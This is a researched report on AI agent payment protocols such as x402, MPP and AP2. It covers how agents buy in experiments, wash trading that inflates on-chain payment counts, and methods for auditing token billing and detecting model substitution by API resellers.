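1. The agent finds suppliers and proposes a plan with an estimated budget.
2. The owner approves the plan by setting a spending limit, which a program on a blockchain records.
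3. The agent buys photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and pays with vouchers.
4. The suppliers add up their vouchers and claim the total.

In October, Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, described a video in which a maker of granola bars gives her agent $400 to run a social media campaign. That single approval covers the advertising space, images, music and script. Mastercard (2026) says that software enforces the limit, every agent has a credential, and the company guarantees settlement. The guarantee assures suppliers that they will get paid, but it does not assure the owner that the images were worth buying.

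| System | Where a person approves | What the approval covers | What no person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Nowhere in the protocol, though someone may decide how much to put in the wallet | At most, the wallet's balance | The choice of seller, the price and the signature |
| MPP | Before each payment, if the developer follows the recommendation | One payment | The same steps as in x402, if the agent pays automatically |
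| AP2, user present | At the final checkout | One basket and its price | The search that led to the basket |
| AP2, user absent | Before the agent shops | Limits on a purchase | The choice of goods and seller within those limits |
| Agent Pay for Machines | After the agent proposes a plan | A budget for many purchases | Each purchase within the budget |

### What a valid signature shows

A digital signature shows that whoever controls the wallet's key approved these exact terms, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the agent compared prices or needed the summary. If the research agent bought the same summary again by mistake, the second payment would also pass the facilitator's check.

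When software only gives advice, people have time to catch such errors. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that a trading signal can be wrong without immediately moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction changes who owns what. Gong argues that overseers must ask whether every economically important step stayed within the principal's mandate. That is hard to answer when one agent relies on several others. Even so, staying within the mandate is a lower standard than buying well, because an agent can do so and still waste the whole budget.

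### How well agents buy

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test buying decisions. Some agents represented customers who wanted, for example, a restaurant with particular Mexican dishes and free parking. Others represented competing businesses. The buying agents could search, exchange messages, receive proposals and pay. At first they did not know which businesses could meet a request or at what price, and the selling agents did not know the customers' budgets.

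The strongest models came close to the best possible outcome, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality. A seller could therefore steer buyers without deceiving anyone, by answering first. Bansal and colleagues also tested deliberate manipulation by sellers and report vulnerabilities across models.

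The experiment used synthetic customers and businesses and older models than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed. But if agents still favour fast replies, sellers have a reason to spend money on speed instead of quality. An overseer could not detect this preference from payment records, because an x402 payment looks the same whether the agent considered one offer or twenty.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded real goods on their behalf for a week. Each agent had $100 to spend, and no employee could intervene or approve a deal.

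Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Goods changed hands in only one version, in which every agent used Opus and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices. Across items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a fifth of the median price of $12. One person's agent bought a broken folding bike for $38 when the seller's agent was Haiku, and the same bike for $65 when it was Opus.

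The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if the model made no difference to their preferences.

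Instructions to bargain aggressively did not make up for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but almost entirely because they started with higher asking prices. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less either.

The participants were volunteers from one company trading second-hand goods with no obvious market price, and Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial. A standard service like a document summary should be easier to price. But the participants could review each deal, which an analyst whose agent makes thousands of purchases could not do. One participant discovered that Claude had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, whereas nobody is likely to notice a duplicate summary that costs 0.4 cents.

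### Controls before the signature

To prevent a bad purchase, an overseer has to act before the wallet signs. Since nobody can review every 0.4-cent payment, most of the checking has to happen in software. These checks are safer in the wallet, or in another program the agent cannot change, than in the agent's instructions.

A spending cap of $10 a day still allows 2,500 summaries at 0.4 cents each, whether or not anyone needs them. A cap on individual payments limits spending even less, because the agent can make as many small payments as it likes. Hodge notes that controls designed for people fail because agents' payments are smaller than nearly every value threshold and more numerous than nearly every count threshold. An operator can limit the number of payments as well as their value, but a limit on one wallet doesn't cover what the agent spends from another. Caps also don't prevent overpaying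 within the budget. The bike buyer in Project Deal had $100 to spend, so both $38 and $65 would have been allowed.

A list of approved sellers stops the agent from paying unknown sellers. Mastercard's credentials could help an operator compile one, since they are meant to establish trust between buyers and sellers. But approval is based on what someone knew about the seller at the time. The seller may later raise its prices, switch to a cheaper model or pass the work to a supplier that nobody has approved. A short list also excludes newcomers that might charge less.

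A quote check compares the server's payment request with what the buyer expected, as MPP's rules require. It can catch a request for $4 instead of 0.4 cents, an unexpected coin or an unfamiliar address. Judging whether a price is reasonable is harder, because the software needs another price to compare it with. If the agent estimates that price, the check repeats any mistake in the estimate. Quotes from other sellers are more independent, but they don't help much if every seller charges too much.

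The wallet could also sign only after the agent has collected several quotes. This would reduce the advantage of answering first but delay the purchase. It would not guarantee a good choice, since the agents in Magentic Marketplace did worse as the market grew. The agent would also still have to pay before it could read the summary.

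## What the payment records show about the size of this economy

x402 payments settle on public blockchains, so anyone can count them, although the records do not include what the buyer received. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted the payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. About 85 per cent of the payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. By their estimate, trade between independent parties was worth somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million.

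Even the total depends on which transfers are counted as x402 payments. The Base blockchain does not label them, because the web messages that make a payment x402 are never recorded there. Ling and colleagues therefore counted a transfer of the stablecoin USDC only if the payer had signed the type of authorisation that x402 uses and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. Without the facilitator requirement, the total rises to $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted such an authorisation gives $42.3 billion, most of it unrelated to x402.

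### Why automation no longer gives fraud away

Wash trading means payments between accounts under common control that create the appearance of trade. To find it in cryptocurrency markets, investigators look for accounts that behave like machines, trading around the clock, at regular intervals and in identical amounts. Often one wallet has funded many of these accounts.

An honest AI agent may work through the night and pay the same listed price for every call, and its operator may have good reasons to fund a thousand such agents from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore needed a test that did not depend on how the payer behaves. Their value-closure test is based on where the money ends up, because a seller has no ordinary reason to send its income back to the wallet that funded its customers.

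Suppose an operator gives ten wallets $10 each. Each wallet makes 1,000 one-cent payments to an eleventh wallet, which then returns the $100 to the operator. The blockchain now shows 10,000 payments from ten buyers, and the operator can repeat the process with the same $100.

To find such loops, Ling and colleagues traced who had funded each wallet. They grouped wallets into a cluster if they shared a funder that had funded almost no other wallets, or if their addresses shared a pattern too unusual to be chance. They did not count cryptocurrency exchanges as shared funders, since an exchange's customers may not know each other. They then sorted every payment into one of three categories.

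| Category | Test | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the payment took place in a cluster that no money left | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

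No category is called "genuine", because nothing on the blockchain can prove that a payment was.

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster centres on a payment service called lnpay. A single funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and these wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving wallet. Of the $415,765 that arrived there, 98 per cent went back to the funder. The other $6,917 left the loop, so Ling and colleagues classified the payments as internal rather than fictitious.

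They do not accuse these clusters' operators of fraud. A platform that holds its customers' money could produce similar records while doing real business off the blockchain. But its internal transfers would still not be purchases by independent customers, just as entries in a card processor's own ledger are not sales.

The clusters are inferences, and some are based only on shared funding. If Ling and colleagues treat the members of those clusters as possibly independent, fictitious and internal payments together fall from 85 to 72 per cent of the total.

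### What the two bounds mean

The upper bound of $20.3 million is the total of all payments that Ling and colleagues could not prove fictitious, including the internal payments. The lower bound of $187,861 is the amount that services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue received from wallets that had not been linked to the recipient. Those services received $13.3 million in total, so almost 99 per cent of their income came from wallets linked to the recipient.

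The true figure could be well above the lower bound, because a legitimate seller doesn't have to be in the catalogue, but it could also be below that bound. The three self-paying wallets got their first money from exchanges, and Ling and colleagues detected them only because they paid themselves. If an operator funded its buyers through an exchange and had them pay a seemingly unrelated seller, the payments would probably count as unattributed.

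Ling and colleagues also trained models on a sample of payers that seven people had judged by their behaviour. The models flagged 88 per cent of the unattributed payers as resembling manufactured ones. This is weak evidence, because both the people and the models relied on kinds of behaviour that honest agents also show. Ling and colleagues exclude the figure from their bounds.

The pattern of payments gives another reason to doubt that agents are hiring each other through x402 on any significant scale. If they were, many wallets would both earn and spend, as one agent paid a second and the second paid a third. On Base, large recipients mostly had separate groups of payers. Among the top 40 recipients, the typical pair had no payer in common. An electricity company's billing records would look much the same, so the pattern does not prove manipulation. The records could also hide some chains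 of payments between agents, because an agent can use separate wallets for earning and spending.

### Why it costs so little to inflate the count

Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. The estimate is rough because it relies on 39 sampled payments. Its range is $96,000 to $554,000, and a larger sample spread across facilitators and months gave $142,996. In x402, the facilitator pays these fees, so the operators who made the payments needed only working capital, most of which came back to them.

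They also stood to gain from high payment counts, because public rankings order services by the number of payments they receive and promoters of some digital coins cite payment counts. The first surge in payments in the study, in October 2025, coincided with the launch of PING, a coin that people could create by making an x402 payment.

The largest sustained drop in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the biggest facilitator introduced a fee per payment. Several fleets of wallets shut down within days of that date, so Ling and colleagues cannot say how much of the drop the fee caused. The release of x402's second version in December had no visible effect on payments.

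The number of payers fell while the number of payments rose. Base had 175,234 paying wallets in October 2025 and 46,791 in December, while the average wallet went from 23 payments a month to 920. If more people had been giving agents money to spend, the number of wallets should have grown too.

### How much of the trade comes from AI agents

Independent parties can trade through x402 without AI, since an ordinary script can make the same payments. Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share. He started with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, made since May 2025 on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. He then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million of likely commerce.

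Hodge then applied two tests to identify agents. Under the permissive test, payers counted as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. Under the strict test, they also had to keep this up for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5 per cent of the likely commerce by the permissive test (about $1.92 million over sixteen months) and 0.6 per cent by the strict test (about $154,000). Even the higher figure is less than 4 per cent of the original $52.7 million.

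The requirement that amounts vary may exclude many real agents. Hodge assumes that an agent tries different products, whereas a script pays the same price repeatedly. The research agent in the earlier example would fail this test if it spent all day buying 0.4-cent summaries from one seller. Hodge acknowledges that many agents may have a single purpose and that the test would misclassify them as scripts. The limit on average payments also excludes any agent that mostly makes larger purchases.

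Other errors make the figures too high. A script that buys several products at different prices could be counted as an agent. The screens for likely commerce also seem too weak to catch a cluster like lnpay's, because 337 wallets under common control look like 337 separate buyers. Some of the $25.62 million may therefore be the same money circulating among such wallets.

The currency is much less uncertain. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of the $52.7 million settled in USDC.

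### What the buyers pay for

Chainalysis, another blockchain-tracing company, reported in October 2026 on what x402 payments buy. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the largest category was model inference (running an AI model to get an answer), followed by data and search services. Wallets in the United States made 88.1 per cent of the inference payments and Chinese wallets 0.1 per cent, a gap that Chainalysis links to the free open models available in China. Chinese wallets made about 90 per cent of the payments for code audits, mostly to a service called AgentLISA.

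Agents appear to use x402 mainly to buy compute, though they don't use compute as money. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* mentions other purchases, such as browser sessions, generated images, and text extraction from web pages at one cent per query. The companies selling these services also accept cards, but x402 lets a developer try a service once without subscribing.

Hodge's monthly breakdown shows a less consistent pattern. Much of the spending in late 2025 went to speculation on new coins and a burst of payments to one AI-analysis service. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went to a single payment contract, a program on the blockchain that collects and forwards funds. Spending on AI services returned in mid-2026, but customers paid through an intermediary. Each of these shifts involved only one or a few recipients, so a ranking of categories for the whole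 period is weak evidence of what a typical agent buys.

Most payments are tiny, but almost all of the money moves in larger ones. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, over 87 per cent of them for less than 10 cents. Payments above $1 make up 95 per cent of the value, according to Chainalysis data in crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

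Chainalysis also found that the median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Around 90 per cent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón thinks this suggests that developers are funding ongoing work rather than experiments. That may be true, but an operator who runs many wallets by script would also fund them, use them at once and top them up. In Ling and colleagues' data, the wallets behind fictitious and internal payments were unusually persistent, with only about 2 per cent active on just one day, compared with 73 per cent of all paying wallets.

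### Why the published totals disagree

Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days. The protocol's own website, which Bloomberg cited, reported $24 million. The blockchain-data company Allium counted about $3 million. An analyst at Artemis, another data company, removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles, and arrived at $1.6 million.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) shows how much a loose definition can inflate the total. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted every USDC payment on five blockchains in August 2026 that used the same type of signed authorisation as x402 payments. One program that moves coins between blockchains accounted for 88 per cent of the money. The program's customers were transferring their own funds, many of them hundreds of dollars at a time.

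Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, written with Artemis, uses a narrower definition that leaves out identified wash trading and test payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted every payment on Base by known facilitators over 30 days and did not try to separate linked wallets.

| Measurement | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
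| Ling and colleagues | Base | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues, looser rule | Solana | Same | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge, before screens | Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa and Artemis, adjusted | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
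| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days to 3 August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 |
| Bitquery, all signed USDC payments | Five, without Solana | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Some of these measurements support each other. Ling and colleagues' two totals add up to $53.2 million, close to Hodge's $52.7 million, although Hodge covered a longer period and one more blockchain. But Chainalysis must be leaving out payments that the other researchers include. It counted 138 million payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, barely more than Ling and colleagues had counted by June, yet Jin and colleagues found another 11.6 million in about a month that summer.

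Jin and colleagues conclude that x402 has an active market, with 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers in the 30 days they studied. Five sellers for every buyer is an unusual ratio, and Bitquery's data suggest that it arises because most seller addresses are barely used. Of the 80,642 addresses that received a payment on Base in July, 79,301 received fewer than ten, and under 6 per cent of all the addresses received anything in August. About 1,300 received ten or more in July, and roughly three-quarters of those were still trading a month later.

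A single wallet can also account for much of a month's total. Bitquery found one on Base that had paid the same address about three times a second since mid-July, 13.2 million times in 52 days. At that rate, it made about 5 million payments before Jin and colleagues' sample ended. If the facilitators in that sample submitted those payments, this wallet's payments to that one address would make up about two-fifths of the sample. On Polygon, a few hundred wallets made 5.7 million one-cent payments to a few dozen others. Bitquery calculates that these two flows made up 83 per cent of the payments it attributed to agents, leaving about 2.2 million a month across four blockchains.

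### Payments that outsiders cannot count

All these totals cover only what appears on a blockchain. Dune's *Agentic payments*, which documents a public dataset, explains that an MPP session records only its deposit and settlement there. Visa reports that MPP settled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 transactions in the weeks after its launch in March 2026. Since one settlement can cover a thousand purchases, the number of purchases may be far higher. x402's count overstates purchases because it includes millions of payments that bought nothing from anyone else.

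Credits that agents transfer inside one company may leave no public record. If the research agent and the agent that sells summaries used the same platform, the platform could lower one balance by 4,000 tokens, raise the other, and record both changes in the company's private database. An outsider could at most see a customer buying credits, and couldn't see that purchase if the customer paid by card.

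The researchers who studied AITRAP's reward points could see its records because one of them had created the platform. A company could make its credits easier to count by issuing them as coins on a public blockchain, but an outsider would still have to work out which wallets belonged to the same owner.

Payments between agents could therefore be worth more than any blockchain total if companies run large internal markets, but blockchain data cannot show whether they do.

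### Which figures are harder to fake

An overseer should give very little weight to the number of payments and only slightly more to the number of wallets, since software can create both. The number of services on offer is no more reliable. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but two sources had generated 77 per cent of them and had earned only about $2,234 in total. The listings led to 811 different recipients, of which 249 had earned at least $10.

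Dollar volume is somewhat harder to inflate, because the operator needs capital. But the operator can reuse the same dollars many times, and the fictitious payments in Ling and colleagues' study had a higher total value than the other two categories combined.

Faking payments becomes expensive when the operator loses money on each one. Bitquery describes a checkout service on Base that charged 1 per cent on $5.3 million of sales in August 2026. Faking those sales would have cost about $53,000, unless the person faking them also owned the wallet that collected the fees. Bitquery could not identify that wallet's owner.

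The timing of payments over the day is another clue. Ling and colleagues found that customers of advertised services were much more active at some hours than at others, while wallets in the fictitious and internal clusters paid at nearly the same rate day and night. This clue will stop being useful as soon as anyone relies on it, because an operator can easily script payments to slow down at night. It would also count against an honest agent that works around the clock.

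The best measure of this economy's size on the blockchain is the amount that sellers receive from unconnected buyers and keep. To fake it, an operator has to hide the link between buyer and seller, for example by moving money through an exchange. Outsiders cannot see who owns an exchange account, but the exchange often knows, so an authority that can demand its records could check for a link.

Ling and colleagues suggest looking for evidence outside the payment, such as confirmation that the seller delivered something. That evidence also has to come from an independent party, because an operator who controls both wallets can write both the seller's delivery log and the buyer's receipt.

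## Checking that the compute paid for was delivered

Non-delivery is the easiest failure to notice, but the paying agent can still lose its money. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that no x402 payment scheme holds the money and returns it if the seller fails to deliver, so any refund is a separate transfer.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a test of MPP in which the server accepted a payment and then returned an error instead of the service. If the buyer's program started the purchase again, it paid twice. Retrying with the original proof of payment avoided the second charge, but the protocol kept no lasting record that the payment entitled the buyer to delivery. x402's batched payments can put the seller at risk instead. In another test, the server delivered the service before the money behind the buyer's voucher was reserved.

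An agent can detect an error message more easily than a false token count. A false count would matter if the second agent charged per token instead of a flat 0.4 cents. The second agent has the same difficulty detecting false token counts from the company that sells it model calls.

### Why the seller knows the count and the buyer does not

The seller runs the model, so its software records every token. The buyer gets only the text and the seller's count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a seller could exploit this. It could inflate the quantity by billing for tokens or calls that were made up or unnecessary, or downgrade the quality by using a cheaper model or tool than the one it charges for.

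Suppose a job takes 1,000 output tokens on a model that costs $4 per million tokens to run. An honest seller with no profit margin would charge 0.4 cents. A dishonest seller reports 1,200 tokens and runs a model that costs $1 per million. It collects 0.48 cents and spends 0.1 cents, for a profit of 0.38 cents. Only 0.08 cents of that comes from the false count, and the other 0.3 cents comes from the cheaper model.

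Buyers often cannot see most of the tokens they pay for. Providers hide a model's reasoning because it is long and messy, competitors could use it to train their own models, and it can help people attack the model's safeguards. Sun and colleagues found that four OpenAI reasoning models used between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every token of the answer. At the lower ratio, a 500-token summary would add about 12,500 hidden tokens. At $4 per million tokens, the hidden tokens would cost 5 cents and the summary 0.2 cents. A plain summary probably needs far less reasoning than that, but the buyer cannot directly check how much the model did.

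Services that sell the work of teams of agents reveal even less. In 2025, the agent company Manus charged $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks. Each credit cost a cent, but customers could not tell how many model calls it bought.

Even text that the buyer can read can have more than one possible token count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Tangier, Morocco". The model might produce this as four tokens: "Tang", "ier", a comma and "Morocco". But its vocabulary also contains shorter pieces, so the seller could claim that the model wrote "Mor", "oc" and "co" instead of "Morocco", which raises the count to six, a 50 per cent increase. (The paper says seven, but the split it prints has six.) The text is the same either way, so the buyer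 cannot tell which split the model used.

### Which model wrote the answer

Substitution is a particular concern when an agent buys through a gateway, a company that resells access to many developers' models through one connection. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways from the outside. They first trained a classifier on replies bought directly from the developers, so that it could recognise 24 models by features such as accuracy, the number of reasoning steps and writing style. They then sent the gateways questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, required every answer in the same format, and extracted the same features from the answers.

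The classifier recognised 97 per cent of the GPT-5 replies from OpenAI's own service. Five of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5 scored 89 per cent or more, but the two worst scored 35 and 13 per cent and were probably sending many requests to some other model.

Lin and colleagues also compared each gateway's charges for GPT-4o with its published prices. Eight charged the expected amount, one charged 7.6 per cent too much and one 62.8 per cent too much. This check catches arithmetic errors but relies on the gateway's own token count. It found no discrepancy at one gateway that reported 365,097 output tokens, compared with 201,060 for OpenAI's own service. The gateway's replies may have been longer, or its count may have been wrong.

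In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These services resell access to models in places where the developers do not offer it, and they do not document where their replies come from. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. They examined 24 endpoints (addresses that each claim to serve one named model) at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84 per cent right through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the shadow APIs.

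A fingerprint is statistical evidence. Zhang and colleagues stress that a match with another model suggests substitution but does not prove it, and does not show whether anyone intended to deceive. A service that passes the test may also switch models later.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) raises the further problem of "dilution", in which a gateway replaces only some of the replies. If it replaces one reply in ten at random, an auditor who asks 20 questions has a 12 per cent chance of never reaching the substitute. On average, only two of the 20 answers would come from the substitute, and these are easy to mistake for normal variation. The paper also cites work showing that developers can train a weaker model to pass a fingerprint test.

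### Testing the count on visible text

Artola Velasco and colleagues designed an audit for cases like the Tangier one, where the text is genuine but the token count may not be. A trusted auditor has access to the model and proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor sends the seller a prompt. The seller returns the text and the tokens that it claims the model produced.
2. The auditor makes the model write the same text several times, blocking any token that would lead to different words. The runs can still split the text differently.
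3. The auditor weights each run by how likely the model would be to choose that split without the blocking, and combines the runs into an estimate of the expected length.
4. The evidence from this reply, E, is the reported length minus the expected length.
5. The auditor updates a running score, M, which starts at 1: M(i) = M(i−1) × (1 + λE(i)).
6. If M passes 1/α, the auditor flags the seller.

The auditor chooses both constants. α is the highest acceptable probability of ever flagging an honest seller, and λ sets how strongly each reply affects the score.

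With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the seller adds two tokens to every reply, so each reply multiplies the score by 1.1. The score is 19.2 after 31 replies and 21.1 after 32, so the auditor flags the seller at the 32nd reply. If the seller added only one token to each reply, the auditor would need 62 replies to flag it.

An honest seller's replies may be longer or shorter than expected, but E averages zero. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without borrowing. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however long the gambler plays. The auditor can therefore check the score after every reply and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. λ must be small enough that an unusually short reply cannot make the score negative.

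Real evidence varies more than the evidence in this example, which slows detection. If one reply is two tokens too long and the next is two tokens too short, the score is multiplied by 1.1 and then by 0.9, which lowers it by 1 per cent overall.

Artola Velasco and colleagues tested the method on simulated sellers running three small open models. They audited an honest seller of each model 150 times, for up to 100 replies each time, and never flagged one. They flagged the dishonest sellers within about 70 replies, and sooner when those sellers added more tokens. An auditor can apply the method to old bills that buyers have saved, and so may still catch a seller that has stopped cheating.

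The audit needs the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Anyone can obtain these probabilities for a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). For a proprietary model, the developer would have to give an auditor access, perhaps because a regulator required it. The proof that the audit will eventually flag a dishonest seller also assumes that the seller misreports in the same way throughout.

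### Auditing reasoning that the buyer cannot read

This method checks a count against a text, so it does not work when the seller withholds the text. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit in which the seller keeps most of the reasoning secret but commits to it in advance.

The seller divides the reasoning into blocks and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for every token and every block. It then reduces each token's entry to a hash, a short code that changes if the entry changes. It combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one hash remains, which the auditor receives. Changing, adding or removing a token afterwards would produce a different final hash.

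The buyer then picks some tokens at random. The seller reveals their embeddings and enough other hashes for the auditor to recompute the final hash, which shows that the chosen tokens belong to the set the seller committed to. Two small neural networks then estimate whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. Without the relevance check, a seller could pad the reasoning with random words.

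CoIn detected up to 94.7 per cent of inflated counts while revealing less than 4 per cent of the tokens. When only a tenth of the tokens were fake, it caught 40.1 per cent of cases. The researchers ran the experiments on published reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, after adding fake tokens to it.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents PALACE, which uses a language model trained to predict the number of hidden reasoning tokens from only the question and its answer. A separate program first identifies the subject, so that the predictor can use settings trained for mathematics, coding, medicine or general questions. If the seller's count is too far from the prediction, the auditor flags the reply.

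With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, 88 per cent of PALACE's predictions for general questions were within 33 per cent of the true count, compared with 64 per cent for mathematics, 60 per cent for medicine and 58 per cent for coding. These predictions are too rough to settle a dispute about one bill, but some of the errors cancel out over many bills. The predicted total for a whole set of questions was off by 5 to 17 per cent, depending on the subject. PALACE could therefore help a buyer notice that a seller regularly doubles its counts, but it would be much less useful against a seller that adds 10 per cent.

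The seller supplies both the reasoning that CoIn's auditor samples and the examples that PALACE's predictor learns from. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what a dishonest seller could do with that control. They found that CoIn, PALACE and the statistical audit of Artola Velasco and colleagues could all miss large overcharges.

In the worst case, a seller could inflate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469 per cent without detection, raising an honest bill of $100 to about $1,569. Even when the buyer could read all the reasoning, the seller could overstate the token count by 50.85 per cent. Hoque and colleagues conclude that any audit has this weakness if its evidence comes from the party being audited. A commitment like CoIn's prevents the seller from changing what it submitted, but cannot show that the model produced it while answering the question.

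### Real tokens that nobody needed

A seller can inflate a bill while counting every token correctly, by making the model write longer answers than it otherwise would. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, propose a test for this that needs only ordinary access to the service. The buyer sends 20 questions twice, once as they are and once with an addition that encourages a longer answer. The addition normally makes the answers much longer, but it has much less effect if the seller is already stretching them.

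The test flagged seven of 15 commercial services that resell OpenAI's models. Chen and colleagues say this is not conclusive evidence of deliberate padding, because they could not see how the services were set up. In trials on four open models, the false alarm rate averaged less than 2 per cent but reached 7.3 per cent for one model that had merely been told to be helpful.

All seven flagged services advertised GPT-5.4 or a later model, and none of the four that advertised the older GPT-4o mini was flagged. Newer models may respond less to a request for length even when nobody has tampered with them. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help rule that out.

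### Evidence the seller does not control

Hoque and colleagues recommend tying token counts to evidence the seller doesn't control, which can come from attested hardware, cryptographic proofs, or someone else running the model again. A buyer can also avoid relying on token counts by paying for results instead.

**Attested hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the processor signs a measurement of the loaded software, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A buyer can check this signature before sending any work. If the protected program also counts the tokens and signs the count, the seller cannot change that count.

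The protection slows the machine down because the machine has to encrypt data moving between processors. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 processors lost 4 to 8 per cent of their throughput, the amount of work done per second. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same B200 machine with protection on and off. They measured a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 per cent with some standard set-ups. A 3 per cent loss raises the cost of each token by about 3 per cent, but a 40 per cent loss raises it by two-thirds. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They did not measure the overhead of the attestation itself or test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

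*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's H200 the overhead was high for short inputs processed a few at a time, and fell as the inputs and batches grew. A 0.4-cent summary is a small job, so the seller would need to process many customers' requests together to keep the overhead low.

A valid attestation shows which program the machine loaded. Someone still has to examine that program to make sure it counts correctly and does not pad the answers. The buyer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

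**Cryptographic proofs.** A seller can prove mathematically that a result follows from a stated computation, and a buyer can check the proof without repeating the work or seeing the private data. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a billing system that uses such proofs. It covers a user, an agent, a broker that chooses a provider, and the provider that runs the model.

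Checking receipts individually would not catch a broker that bills an agent's first call twice and leaves out its second, because both receipts on the bill are genuine and the total adds up. TokenProv requires both parties to sign every handover between them, so the provider can show the auditor that it accepted a call missing from the bill. The auditor then matches accepted calls to receipts one by one and recalculates the total.

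With signed receipts alone, TokenProv ran at 94 to 107 per cent of the speed of an ordinary system, and each request took an extra 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing outside the model. But a signature shows only who reported the usage, so TokenProv also needs either attested hardware or a proof to show that the report is correct.

In a test with eight calls, preparing limited proofs while the customer waited took 1.20 seconds. When the provider instead committed to its data in the receipt and prepared a proof only if someone asked for an audit, the wait fell to 8.65 milliseconds. The provider must still produce a proof when audited, but an honest provider that is rarely audited does little of this work. These figures do not cover proving every step of a large model's answer.

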